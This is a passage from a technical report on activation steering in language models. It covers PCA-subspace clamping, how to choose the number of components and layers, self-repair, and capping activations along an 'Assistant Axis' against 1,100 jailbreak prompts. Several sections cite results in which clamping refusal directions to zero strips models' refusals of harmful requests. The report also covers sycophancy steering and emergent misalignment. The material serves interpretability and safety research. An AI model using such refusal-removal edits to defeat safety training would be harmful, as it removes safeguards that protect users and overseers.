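| Outside part only | – | 9.5 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 5.8 | +0.18 |
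| Layer 23 | β | 5.1 | 21.9 | 20.8 | 5.1 | +0.18 |
| Other number of components | β | 8.0 | 18.5 | 17.4 | 7.9 | +0.09 |

Some of the largest shifts in this table are failures. With only the PCA part and β = 1.8, Llama's honesty and sycophancy rates both fell to zero on NLPClaim and Feedback, so every answer was in the "other" category. Gemma's rates on MATH fell to 1.4 percent and zero, respectively. This version would rank first if the comparison used only the fall in sycophancy.

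Moving the steering to layer 23 cut the rank correlation to +0.18, although that layer is only two layers from the chosen one in Llama and Qwen and three in Gemma. At β = 0.5, Gemma gave almost no usable answers on any of the three datasets, although Chen and colleagues describe it as fairly robust to the change of layer.

Control may therefore be steady only near one configuration, although some of the drop could be noise. In the version with β^1.5 and β^0.5, the published rates for Qwen on NLPClaim give a rank correlation of −0.93, but honesty fell only from 28.0 to 24.4 percent, a difference of about three questions. This one result lowers the average over nine combinations by 0.21 compared with a perfect +1.

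### What remains after normalisation

The analysis in this subsection is derived here from the formula and the published figures. The vector μ is an average of differences, so it is probably short compared with a typical activation. If so, h − μ is close to h, and PAS roughly computes

h′ ≈ β(r + βz)

where z now stands for the inside part as a vector. The next normalisation removes the factor β in front. What remains for the following layer is an activation whose inside part has grown by β relative to the rest.

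This could explain how an edit that ignores the signs of the components can still push behaviour in a consistent direction. In Qwen, the inside part accounts for an average of 46 percent of the squared length for sycophantic prompts and 54 percent for honest ones. Setting β = 1.2 raises the sycophantic share to 55 percent, close to the honest average, and β = 1.8 raises it to 73 percent, well above that average. These shares come from a single token in multiple-choice prompts, while the hook edits every token. Chen and colleagues make no claim about the mechanism.

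The front factor still affects how much later layers can change the stream. If half the squared length lies inside the subspace, β = 1.8 makes the activation 2.6 times as long, so a later update of the usual size has 38 percent of its normal relative weight. At β = 0.5, the activation shrinks to about 40 percent of its length, and the same update has 2.5 times its normal relative weight. The versions with exponents (2, 1) and (1.5, 0.5) differ only in this overall length, apart from the small effect of μ, and their rank correlations are +0.92 and +0.48. Either length matters substantially here, or the measurements are too noisy to separate the two versions.

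PAS reduces sycophancy at β above 1, where it pushes the activation's component inside the subspace away from μ. Values below 1 pull that component towards μ, as a partial clamp would, and make the models more sycophantic. Clamping this subspace to μ might therefore increase sycophancy. A baseline taken from honest replies could behave differently, but Chen and colleagues did not test one.

The conceptor method used for comparison is closer to a partial clamp than PAS is. It leaves r unchanged and multiplies each component of the inside part by β times a number between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, it removes more than half the distance to μ along every component. At this setting, honesty fell in six of the nine combinations and rose in three. These results call for caution because the formula would still shrink the inside part at β = 1, yet all nine published results at β = 1 equal those of the unsteered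 model.

### Tuning strength in AxBench

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) show how answers get worse under strong steering, using 500 concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They steered Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at two layers each while the models followed ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that expresses the concept well but ignores the instruction scores zero, as does any answer with a zero on one of the ratings.

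For each concept and method, 14 strengths were tried on half of the instructions, and the best one was scored on the other half. Even with this tuning, adding the mean difference scored 0.239 on average and adding the first principal component scored 0.105, compared with 0.894 for a written prompt. The component was computed from centred activations of texts that contain the concept, which removes the mean shift, but also including texts without the concept made no significant difference.

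Increasing the steering strength always made the models follow instructions less well, regardless of the steering method. At the earlier layers, the concept score rose with strength and then fell, so the strongest settings did worse than moderate ones on both the concept and instruction following. At the later layers, the concept score mostly kept rising.

The benchmark also covers features from sparse autoencoders. Templeton and colleagues (2024) clamped such features, but Wu and colleagues steer by adding them in their main comparison and treat clamping as an ablation. The features scored 0.165 on average. They are single directions that a network learned from a large body of text, so their scores are weak evidence of how a PCA subspace built for one behaviour would perform.

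### Why strong edits damage text

A common explanation for why strong steering degrades text is that it produces activations unlike any the model normally computes. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes how a steered activation can drift from the natural range in length or direction as strength grows or as edits accumulate over tokens, making the text less fluent and more repetitive. One of its remedies combines addition with a two-sided cap, which keeps the projection of the steered activation between a minimum and a maximum.

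Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, choose the strength so that steered activations stay close to those seen with the target behaviour. They record activations at the last prompt token for prompts with and without the behaviour, run PCA on both groups together and keep enough components to explain 40 percent of the variance. In this subspace, they measure the Mahalanobis distance from each activation to the target group's mean. They then add the largest multiple of the difference between the two groups' means that keeps this distance below the 95th percentile for the target group.

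For example, suppose the target group is centred at (0, 0) with a spread of 1 in every direction, the limit is a distance of 2 from the centre, and steering moves activations along the first axis. A token at (−5, 1) can move by up to 6.73, which takes it to the limit at (1.73, 1). A token at (−5, 3) cannot come within the limit, so the method moves it by 5 to (0, 3), the closest it can get to the centre. A fixed push of 10 would move the two tokens to (5, 1) and (5, 3), as far from the centre as they started.

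Vogels and colleagues compared this method with adding a fixed multiple of the mean difference and with their version of MERA, a method by Hedström and colleagues (2025). Their formula for MERA raises the activation's projection to a fixed value if it is lower and otherwise does nothing, so it is a cap in the sense used here. These are their results on open-ended requests for Llama-3.1-8B, where the aim was to change whether the model refuses:

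| Method | Steering score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.86 | 5.39 |
| Mean difference × 1 | 0.75 | 5.00 |
| Mean difference × 1.5 | 0.66 | 5.99 |
| Cap at a fixed projection (MERA) | −1.00 | 27.53 |

A positive score is the share of wrong responses that steering fixed, and a negative score is the share of correct responses that it spoiled. The cap spoiled every correct response and made the text incoherent. In Gemma-2-2B, too, it reduced an answer to fragments of repeated words.

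Vogels and colleagues set the cap's threshold on a dataset of spam messages and then used it for every task. With this cap, the text collapsed on one open-ended task but not on the other two, which concerned hallucination and short-sighted choices. They attribute the collapse to large edits that accumulate over layers and tokens. Evidently, a cap doesn't prevent collapse if its threshold is wrong for the task.

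Their own method had the highest average steering score in all six models, though its perplexity was slightly higher than that of fixed addition. On the refusal task in Gemma-2-2B, adding the mean difference once scored 0.93, compared with 0.92 for their method, and had lower perplexity. A well-chosen fixed strength can therefore match an adaptive one, but it has to be tuned for each model and task.

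### Direction and length

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separated the two effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using datasets about truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes trained on activations rescaled to length 1 detected these concepts almost as well as probes trained on the original activations, while probes trained only on the length did little better than chance.

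They then steered activations to a chosen cosine similarity with the mean difference in two ways. Spherical steering rotates the activation and keeps its length, while the matched additive method adds enough of the direction to reach the same angle and lets the length grow. At high strengths, spherical steering raised perplexity much more than the additive method and lowered MMLU scores more. Lengthening the rotated activation by 20 percent at a cosine of 0.7 cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. Across the lengths they tested, from 0.9 to 1.2 times the original, scores on the target behaviour changed by no more than about 2.5 points.

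Suppose an activation has length 10 and is perpendicular to the steering direction. Rotating it to a cosine of 0.7 shortens the part outside the direction from 10 to 7.1. Reaching the same cosine by addition leaves that part at 10 and lengthens the whole activation to 14. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that when the length is fixed, a concept that takes up a large part of it leaves less room for the rest of the context.

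Normalisation complicates this explanation, because both edits give the next layer the same normalised input. Going by the formulas in the first section, the edits have different effects because later layers add their updates to activations of different lengths. In the longer activation, the original context keeps its size relative to those updates, and the layers' reaction to an unusual input changes the stream less.

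A clamp also leaves the part of the activation outside the subspace unchanged, so these results are no reason to restore the activation's original length afterwards. They do not cover a clamp that removes a large part inside the subspace, which can shorten an activation by far more than a tenth. Aparin and Gaintseva also steered only one layer per model, three quarters of the way up, with a single direction each time.

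### The size of a clamp has a limit

With α up to 1, a clamp moves an activation by at most its distance from the baseline within the subspace, whereas the length of an added vector grows without limit as its coefficient increases. This comparison is also this report's own derivation.

Suppose a token's activation has a projection of 0 on one direction and an orthogonal remainder of length 20. Adding 20 along the direction makes the activation 28.3 long, so after normalisation the remainder is 71 percent of the total length. Adding 60 reduces it to 32 percent, and later layers then receive mostly the steering vector. A full clamp, which sets the projection to a baseline of 5, leaves the remainder at 97 percent.

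The limit on the edit's size depends on the token and the baseline, so the edit can still be large. A token with a projection of 300 would move by 295 under the same clamp. A baseline outside the normal range can damage the text even at α = 1, as MERA's poorly set threshold did in the refusal test. Above α = 1, the clamp overshoots the baseline and the limit no longer holds.

At α = 1, a clamp sets the activation to its target coordinates in the subspace, and raising α further only overshoots them. If the model is still sycophantic, the behaviour may depend on something outside the subspace, later layers may restore it, or the baseline may be wrong. With addition, a researcher can keep raising the coefficient until the behaviour changes or the text becomes incoherent, which makes it harder to notice that the direction was a poor choice.

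For control in both directions, a clamp needs a second reference point. One option is to fix α at 1 and slide the baseline from the average for honest replies to the average for sycophantic ones:

b_t = b_honest + t(b_sycophantic − b_honest)

A sliding baseline sets every token's activation in the subspace to the honest average at t = 0 and to the sycophantic average at t = 1. With a single direction, this is the edit Marshall and colleagues used for refusal. Unlike a partial clamp towards one of the averages, a sliding baseline overwrites the differences between tokens at every setting, even near the model's usual behaviour.

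In both schemes, the coordinates inside the subspace change in proportion to the setting, but the model's behaviour may not. It may barely change over most of the range and then change sharply within a narrow interval. None of the studies above sweeps α for a clamp to a baseline of desired behaviour in a PCA subspace, so it is unknown whether behaviour would change as steadily under such a clamp as it did under PAS.

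## How many components to clamp

The rank k determines how much of each activation a clamp overwrites. A clamp with too few components leaves information about the behaviour in other directions, where later layers can still use it, while one with too many also erases unrelated information and makes the model's text worse. For example, clamping the whole persona space of Lu and colleagues would overwrite between a fifth and a third of the variance in ordinary chat responses.

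A network can keep a behaviour even after a large subspace of its activations is removed. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Yuki Nakamura trained small networks with 128 hidden units on a classification task, then trained them to give a fixed "safe" label in one corner of the input space. An extra training term spread the resulting change in activations over many directions. One group of networks still gave the safe label every time after Nakamura removed the 80 leading directions of that change. Another group, trained with a stronger version of the term, gave it only 10 percent of the time after losing 40 directions. Explained variance would not have revealed this difference, because about 51 directions held 95 percent of the variance of the change in both groups.

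### Singular-value order and causal order

Nakamura then tested three chat models, in a section of the paper titled "SVD Order Is Not Causal Order". The behaviour was refusal of harmful requests, and the results matter here only as measurements of how many dimensions a behaviour occupies. Nakamura ran each chat model and its base version, which lacks the chat training, on the same 200 harmful requests in the same chat format. Singular value decomposition of the activation differences at the last prompt token, without centring, gave the directions. The edit was a full clamp to zero of the first k directions across a band of middle layers, and random subspaces of equal rank served as controls. Each condition used 100 held-out prompts. The table gives the percentage refused:

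| k | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, random subspace | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 97 | 97 | 96 |
| 1 | 85 | 97 | 92 |
| 3 | 80 | 94 | 54 |
| 5 | 92 | 93 | 24 |
| 10 | 66 | 96 | 6 |
| 20 | 10 | 87 | 1 |
| 50 | 3 | 95 | 1 |

In Gemma-2-9B, clamping one direction cut refusals from 99 percent to almost zero, while clamping a random rank-3 subspace left them at 99 percent. Qwen's refusals declined gradually and levelled off at about 20 clamped directions. Llama also needed about 20, but its refusals rose again at five directions before falling sharply.

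With 100 prompts, these rates have standard errors of up to 5 points. Llama's rise from 80 to 92 percent is about two and a half standard errors, so it may be partly noise. The random rank-20 subspace lowered Llama's refusal rate by 10 points, which is about as unlikely to be due to chance as that rise, but the rank-50 one lowered it by only 2.

Some of the fall in refusals at ranks 20 and 50 could be due to damaged text. Nakamura counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained one of 15 key phrases, so incoherent text would count as a non-refusal. A language model judge agreed with this method on 150 Llama answers, but none came from a clamp above rank 5.

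When Llama's directions were clamped one at a time, the size of their effects did not follow the order of their singular values. Clamping the first direction lowered refusals from 97 to 84 percent. Refusals were 99 percent with only the second clamped, and 94 percent with only the third, fourth or fifth, so only the first had an effect clearly larger than the noise. If the effects were additive, clamping all five together would have lowered refusals to 77 percent, but they fell only to 92. Nakamura suggests that several directions can each support refusal, so that removing one changes little while another remains, but notes that other explanations also fit the data.

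In all three models, the share of variance explained would have been a poor guide to how many directions to clamp. Reaching 95 percent took an average of 12 directions in Llama, 16 in Qwen and 17 in Gemma, even though Gemma required the fewest to change its behaviour. A threshold of 80 percent gave about one direction in every model, which is about right for Gemma but would have left most refusals in place in the other two.

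### Why a component's variance does not predict its effect

To a first approximation, an edit along one direction changes the output by the distance moved times the output's sensitivity to movement in that direction. PCA measures only the typical distance. Suppose component A has a variance of 100 and component B a variance of 1, so activations typically lie 10 from the mean along A and 1 along B. If the output changes by 0.01 per unit along A and by 1 per unit along B, clamping to the mean typically changes the output by 0.1 for A and by 1 for B. A would explain 99 percent of their combined variance, but clamping it would have a tenth of the effect of clamping B. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) expresses the same idea as a product of variance and sensitivity.

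Variance also doesn't measure how far a component's mean lies from the baseline. By the edit-size formula given earlier, if B's mean is 10 from the baseline, the clamp moves nearly every token's activation by about 10 along B, even though B's variance is only 1.

In GPT-2, *Variance Is Not Importance* reports, 2 of 768 dimensions hold 90 percent of the variance after the third block. The accompanying experiment is the mirror image of a clamp, because it keeps the leading components and discards the rest:

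| Components kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| All 768 | 100% | 47 |

Even the last 0.1 percent of the variance contains information necessary for the model to predict text. Massive activations probably account for much of this contrast between variance and importance for prediction, since Delisle and Tan found that the first token dominates GPT-2's first component. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment with a similar pattern, in which replacing values along the highest-variance direction with values from other texts had no effect on the model's function at positions after the first token.

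### Directions that induce refusal and directions that suppress it

Adding a direction can produce a behaviour even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction to produce it. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) therefore added combinations of k directions to see whether a model would refuse harmless requests, and clamped the same k directions to zero to see whether it would stop refusing requests it normally refuses. They call a behaviour t-dimensionally steerable if both effects grow until k reaches t and then level off.

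Ranks of 1, 2, 3 and 5 were tested in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 50 requests per setting and three sampled answers to each request. An answer counted as a success only if it was also coherent, which avoids the scoring problem in Nakamura's test.

Refusals that come from safety training were one-dimensional by this definition, because a single direction nearly saturated the additive effect and was enough for suppression. For refusals in general contexts, five directions did not give reliable control. Wang and colleagues built these directions from refusing and helpful answers to harmless questions, and tested suppression partly on prompts that instructed the model to refuse everything. In Llama, the additive effect levelled off at about three directions with one way of constructing them, but clamping remained ineffective in all four test settings. In Qwen, clamping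 changed the refusals but damaged the text, and incoherence was already lowering the scores at ranks 3 and 5. Directions found from safety-triggered refusals also did little to suppress refusals in general contexts.

This asymmetry has a simple mathematical explanation, derived here. When a researcher adds directions, a larger subspace can always match a smaller one because the extra coefficients can be set to zero. Clamping instead overwrites every component in the subspace, so a larger rank can undo part of the effect or damage something else.

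The method for finding directions also mattered. Wang and colleagues compared centred PCA, singular value decomposition without centring, and the centres of clusters of paired differences. For safety-triggered refusals, all three worked in Qwen, but only the two without centring worked in Llama. Centring removes the mean difference, which may explain why centred PCA did not work in Llama.

Nakamura needed about 20 directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whereas Wang and colleagues needed one in the same model. Much of the gap probably comes from what each compared to find the directions. Nakamura compared a chat model with its base version, and Wang and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones. Nakamura's first direction mostly reflected a shift that also occurs on harmless requests. Its cosine similarity with the mean difference between harmful and harmless requests averaged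 0.34, which rose to 0.77 after subtracting the average shift on harmless requests. This explanation is incomplete, because the similarity in Gemma was only 0.39 and one direction still sufficed there. Even so, the number of directions needed evidently depends on which set of directions is used as well as on the behaviour.

### A six-dimensional character count

Some quantities need several components because the model stores them along a curve. The line-breaking experiment in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* studied one such quantity, the number of characters Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, has produced since the last line break. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues used six principal components, which explained 95 percent of the variance among the average activations after layer 2 for counts from 1 to 150.

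The averages lie on a curve that twists through all six dimensions, so one direction is not enough to capture it, even though a linear probe could predict the count from the activations with an R² of 0.985, accounting for 98.5 percent of the count's variance. On a straight line, 150 evenly spaced counts would span 149 times the distance between neighbours, so either the vectors would have to be very long or the gaps very small. A curve keeps the vectors at similar lengths and neighbouring counts distinguishable. It also lets attention compare the count with the line width by rotating one curve onto another.

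Suppose angles are represented as points on a circle, with 60 degrees at (0.5, 0.87) and 180 degrees at (−1, 0). To change 180 degrees to 60, a clamp has to set both coordinates. If its rank is too low and it sets only the first, the result is (0.5, 0), which lies inside the circle and doesn't correspond to any angle.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the subspace in two ways. They first substituted averages as described earlier, which changed whether the model broke a line of 42 characters even when they confined the edit to the six dimensions. This edit subtracts the average for the true count and adds the average for another, so it preserves the token's deviation from the average for its true count, which a full clamp would erase.

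The second test clamped the subspace to zero at one early layer, with random subspaces of the same rank as controls. Clamping raised the loss substantially only when the next token was a line break, so the subspace seems to contain little that the model needs for other predictions. Gurnee and colleagues warn against assuming this in general, because unrelated features can share a subspace. They consider such overlap less likely here because the character count is active at almost every token.

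Later in the same computation, the model estimates how many characters remain before the line is full. Two components explained 92 percent of the variance in the relevant attention outputs, and similar tests confirmed that this subspace affects line breaks. The range of values is smaller, so fewer dimensions can keep them apart. The appropriate rank can therefore change between stages of the computation, even within one task.

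### Persona subspaces found by repeated probing

Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, let a classifier decide the rank. They ran Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with and without an instruction to adopt a persona, such as using emoji or replying in Chinese. A linear classifier learned to tell the two apart, and they removed the direction it used. They then trained a new classifier on what remained and repeated the process until accuracy fell to chance. The removed directions form the persona subspace, so the method involves no PCA. These are the ranks at layer 20:

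| Persona | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 22 | 27 |
| Capital letters | 22 | 35 |
| Indian culture | 20 | 33 |
| Chinese | 23 | 36 |
| Refusal | 22 | 26 |
| Frustrated | 18 | 28 |

To steer, they multiply the part of the activation inside the subspace by a factor β and leave the rest unchanged. In this report's notation, this is a clamp to zero with strength α = 1 − β. A negative β makes α greater than 1, which reverses the sign of that part.

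Suppressing subspaces of similar rank had very different effects. In Llama, the emoji and refusal subspaces both had rank 22, but suppression lowered the emoji score by 54 percent and the refusal score by 4.3 percent. In Qwen, the reductions were 76.7 and 1.5 percent. The rank at which a classifier fails is therefore a poor predictor of how strongly the subspace controls the behaviour.

For emoji, most of these directions were probably unnecessary, since the classifier was already perfect with the first one. As Malik and ElSherief enlarged the subspace, the average number of emoji in an answer rose from 9.5 to 13.5, but the later directions began to erase information about the content. Refusal had no such early plateau. As they suppressed more of its 22 directions, the model's answers changed after a few directions for some categories of request and only after many for others, with wide variation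 within categories. A single fixed rank would therefore be too small for some prompts and larger than necessary for others.

The stopping rule also depends on the choice of classifier. In Llama, after the linear classifier's accuracy had fallen to chance, two non-linear classifiers still identified the persona with 63 to 79 percent accuracy. Later layers are also non-linear, so they might use the remaining information.

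### Comparing ways to choose k

Explained variance is the easiest criterion to compute, but the rank it gives depends heavily on the matrix. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), which concerns probes for hallucinated answers, provides the last row of this comparison:

| Activations | Components for 95% of the variance |
|---|---|
| Averages for 150 character counts | 6 |
| Llama chat minus base model, same format | 12 |
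| The same differences, centred | 78 |
| Llama chat minus base model, different formats | about 46 |
| Activations for hallucination probes | 97–184 |

Centring alone raises the number of components for Llama from 12 to 78, because a shared mean shift accounts for most of the uncentred total. The number also depends on sample size. At one middle layer of Llama, the same-format count rose from 9 with 50 pairs to 17 with 200.

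The participation ratio replaces the arbitrary threshold with a formula. If λ₁ to λ_d are the variances along all the principal components, it is

(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

The participation ratio is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) explains it as the number of equally active dimensions that would give the same spectrum. It is 1 if all the variance lies along one component and d if the variance is equal in all d directions. For variances of 16, 4 and 4, it is 24²/288 = 2. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes setting the ranks of its subspaces with this ratio.

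A long tail of small components barely affects the participation ratio. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) contrasts this ratio with effective rank, an entropy-based measure that is more sensitive to the tail. If one component has a variance of 90 and a hundred others have 0.1 each, the participation ratio is 1.2, the effective rank is 2.2, and the 95 percent rule selects 51 components.

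A shift that all activations share also does not change the ratio. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) recorded activations for 1,000 persona prompts in Qwen3-235B and found that fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the ratio at the final layer by 10.5 percent. The property was useful there, because it meant that moving every persona equally towards a darker character could not have caused the drop. For a clamp, the same property is a weakness, because the ratio leaves out the average distance to the baseline, which can be the most important part of the edit.

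A classifier score at least uses labels for the behaviour, but it measures how well a classifier can predict the behaviour from the subspace, not how the model uses the subspace. It also needs held-out data, because a linear classifier in 4,096 dimensions can generally fit any labelling of 700 activations, including a random one. Chen and colleagues used such a score to choose their number of components, and their rescaling edit gave much less steady control with other numbers.

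Of the ways to choose k, the number of components to clamp, only plotting the model's behaviour against k measures how the clamp changes that behaviour. This takes more computation because the model has to generate answers at every k. The character-counting study and both refusal studies used versions of this test. All three used a baseline of zero, so the values of k they found may not carry over to a baseline of desired behaviour.

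The evidence supports the following procedure:

1. Fix the layers, token positions, baseline and strength, then generate answers at ranks such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.
2. At each rank, repeat the edit with several random subspaces. In *Angular Steering* (2025), rotating activations in a random plane had little or no effect in five of six models, so a single draw or a single model could mislead.
3. Make the random edits comparable in size, since an ordinary random subspace contains much less of the activation. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) draws random directions with the same covariance as the residual stream for a related test, and the same draws could define subspaces for a clamp.
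4. Score the behaviour and the coherence of the answers separately, and measure the loss on unrelated text.
5. Choose the smallest rank at which the behaviour has levelled off and the other measures have not yet worsened, and confirm it on new prompts. Near a rate of 50 percent, 100 prompts give a standard error of 5 points and 400 give 2.5.

If the text deteriorates before the behaviour levels off, as it did for general refusals in Qwen, no rank of that subspace will work well, and finding a better contrast is more promising than adding components. If the curve is irregular, as in Llama, the best subspace may not consist of the first k components. A researcher can then unclamp one component at a time and drop from the subspace any whose release does not bring the behaviour back. This identifies redundant components that tests of single directions miss, though none of these studies tried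 it.

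## Which layers to clamp, and how many

A clamp fixes the coordinates inside the subspace at the layer where the hook runs, but every later layer can change them again. Suppose a clamp at layer 20 moves a token's projection from 9 to a baseline of 2, and each of the next four layers adds 1.5 along the same direction, as it would have without the clamp. At layer 24 the projection is 8, which is 6 above the baseline but 7 below the unclamped value of 15. Later layers may also add more than usual in response to the edit. If each adds 3 instead of 1.5, the projection reaches 14, only 1 below the unclamped value.

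Clamping again at later layers deals with both problems inside the subspace. With a full clamp at every layer from 20 to 24, the projection in the second case never rises above 5 before the next hook resets it.

### How later layers undo an edit

Layers partly cancel each other even in an unedited model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the updates that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, these updates had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show it.

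Patrawala and colleagues then changed the size of one layer's update before the next layer read it. The next layer's opposition grew nearly linearly with the size of the update. When they removed the update completely, some layers, mostly early ones, wrote part of it back. They caution that such extreme edits put the model in states that don't occur in normal use.

They also estimated which directions a layer corrects. To a first approximation, a layer responds to a small change Δ in its input by adding JΔ, where J is the layer's Jacobian matrix. If J only scales Δ by a factor λ, the change after the layer is (1 + λ)Δ. The layer cancels the change when λ = −1, passes it through unchanged when λ = 0, and enlarges it by half when λ = 0.5. For the fifty most prominent directions in the previous layer's update, λ clustered near −1 and 0.5 wherever the layers were correcting each other.

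The same arithmetic should apply to a clamp, although this is a derivation, and Patrawala and colleagues did not test one. If a clamp moves an activation by 7 along a direction with λ = −0.5, only 3.5 of that change remains one layer later. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that additive steering often needs very large coefficients because it has to overcome this correction. Enlarging a clamp in the same way would overshoot its baseline, so the natural alternative is to repeat it at several layers.

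*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tracked added vectors through the later layers of a model. The cosine similarity between the edited and unedited streams rose back towards 1, and the projection of their difference onto the added direction decayed exponentially. The rise in similarity alone would be weak evidence of correction, because both runs keep receiving similar updates that eventually outweigh the original difference. The shrinking projection is stronger evidence that the later layers remove the vector.

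Later layers can also recover the removed information through attention, by reading it from any tokens that the clamp skips. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studied a related case, in which models recover from corrupted words in their input. The researchers copied activations between runs to find which positions affected the answer. At the first layer of a 10-layer model, corrupted positions had about 20 times the effect of clean ones, but by layers 3 and 4 the clean positions had the larger effect. Disabling all eight attention heads at a single layer barely changed average accuracy, so the recovery did not depend on any one layer.

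If the clamp covers every token, attention above the hook can't copy the component directly, but it can still rebuild the component from related information outside the subspace.

### Self-repair

Interpretability researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues disabled the attention heads that normally supply a name and found that backup heads became active. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect in a 7-billion-parameter model and named it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

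More recently, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) proposed in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of the compensation is already present before the edit. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for a little over half of the gap between the scores for "true" and "false". They moved these neurons in steps from their normal activation to the activation for the opposite verdict, and measured the contributions of 81 later directions at each step.

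For 68 of these directions, the contribution changed in proportion to the remaining signal. Ahmad and colleagues call 52 of them counterweights, meaning that their contribution shifts towards the verdict as the signal weakens. Many counterweights oppose the verdict in the unedited model, so weakening the signal also weakens their opposition. In Gemma-2-9B, one counterweight's contribution went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the signal weakened and then reversed. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation the researchers checked.

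As a simplified example, suppose a component adds 10 to the score for an unwanted answer, and a later neuron subtracts 30% of whatever the component adds, which here is 3. Clamping the component to zero then lowers the score by 7 instead of 10, and a half-strength clamp lowers it by 3.5. The compensation grows steadily with the strength of the clamp, with no threshold. Clamping the later layers too may not prevent it, because the neuron can write outside the subspace. The evidence comes from edits to single neurons on one task with a one-word answer, so it may not apply to long replies.

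### Too early or too late

An early clamp may act before the model has computed the behaviour it is meant to control. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, looked for sparse-autoencoder features in the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B-IT that distinguish the Assistant, role-played characters and characters in stories. They kept features that passed several filters, then steered with each one and classified its effect:

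| | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features kept | 108 | 225 | 196 |
| Change the tone | 5 | 48 | 36 |
| Introduce a concept, such as animals | 2 | 24 | 42 |
| Bring out the Assistant | 8 | 5 | 2 |

Features for a character's tone and subject matter were rare at layer 9, so a clamp there would probably leave later layers to compute most of both. By contrast, four of the features that bring out the Assistant at layer 9 made the model step out of a role or story and comment on it as an assistant, and none of this kind appeared at the later layers. The right depth therefore depends on which part of a behaviour the clamp targets. The exact counts depend on the filters and on the autoencoders, which were trained separately for each layer.

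Danilov and colleagues left out layer 29, where only five layers remained, because preliminary steering there had little effect. An edit changes the final scores directly through the residual stream, but it can affect further computation only in the layers above it. *Detecting the Disturbance* likewise reports that adding vectors at layer 20 left little opportunity to affect the output.

### The activation-capping experiment

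Lu and colleagues ran the largest test of a clamp across a range of layers. They capped activations along the Assistant Axis, which they define as the mean difference in activations between the default Assistant and other roles. Because the cap is one-dimensional, the experiment gives no direct evidence about clamping a PCA subspace of higher rank.

Models tended to behave worse when their projections on the axis were lower. In simulated conversations, they stayed near their default during coding help but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The latest user message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the next reply's projection. In a separate test, the projection of a first reply correlated with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn, with absolute correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

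Lu and colleagues tested the cap on 1,100 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its rules. Each combined an instruction to play a harmful character with a harmful question. Three unedited models gave harmful responses to between 65.3 and 88.5 percent of these prompts, but to only 0.5 to 4.5 percent when given the question alone. A language model scored the responses and agreed with a human on 91.6 percent of a sample of 200.

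They measured side effects on four benchmarks: IFEval for following instructions (541 problems), MMLU Pro for general knowledge (1,400), GSM8k for mathematics (1,000) and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence (171). The cap applied to every token. For each model, they varied the threshold, the width of the layer range and the position of its centre:

| | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 64 | 80 |
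| Widths tried | 4, 8, 16 | 8, 16, 24 |
| Distance between range centres | 2 layers | 4 layers |
| Thresholds tried (percentiles) | 1, 25, 50, 75 | 1, 25, 50, 75 |
| Best layers | 46–53 | 56–71 |
| Best threshold | 25th percentile | 25th percentile |

The best settings reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent in relative terms without an overall loss on the benchmarks, and some settings slightly improved benchmark scores. Starting from rates of 65.3 to 88.5 percent, a 60 percent cut would leave 26 to 35 percent of responses harmful, still far more than without a jailbreak.

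Lu and colleagues chose the best settings using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks on which they report results. This overlap probably explains little of the drop in harmful responses, because a rate measured on 1,100 prompts has a standard error of only about 1.5 points, but it could explain the small benchmark gains. They also chose settings by the sum of the changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another.

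### What the threshold means

The thresholds come from the projections of 912,000 responses per model, some from the default Assistant and the rest from other characters. Lu and colleagues observe that the 25th percentile of these projections is close to the default Assistant's average. If default responses spread evenly around that average, about half of them fall below the floor. In that case, the cap edits many ordinary replies as well as ones that have drifted, and acts much like a one-sided clamp to the Assistant's average.

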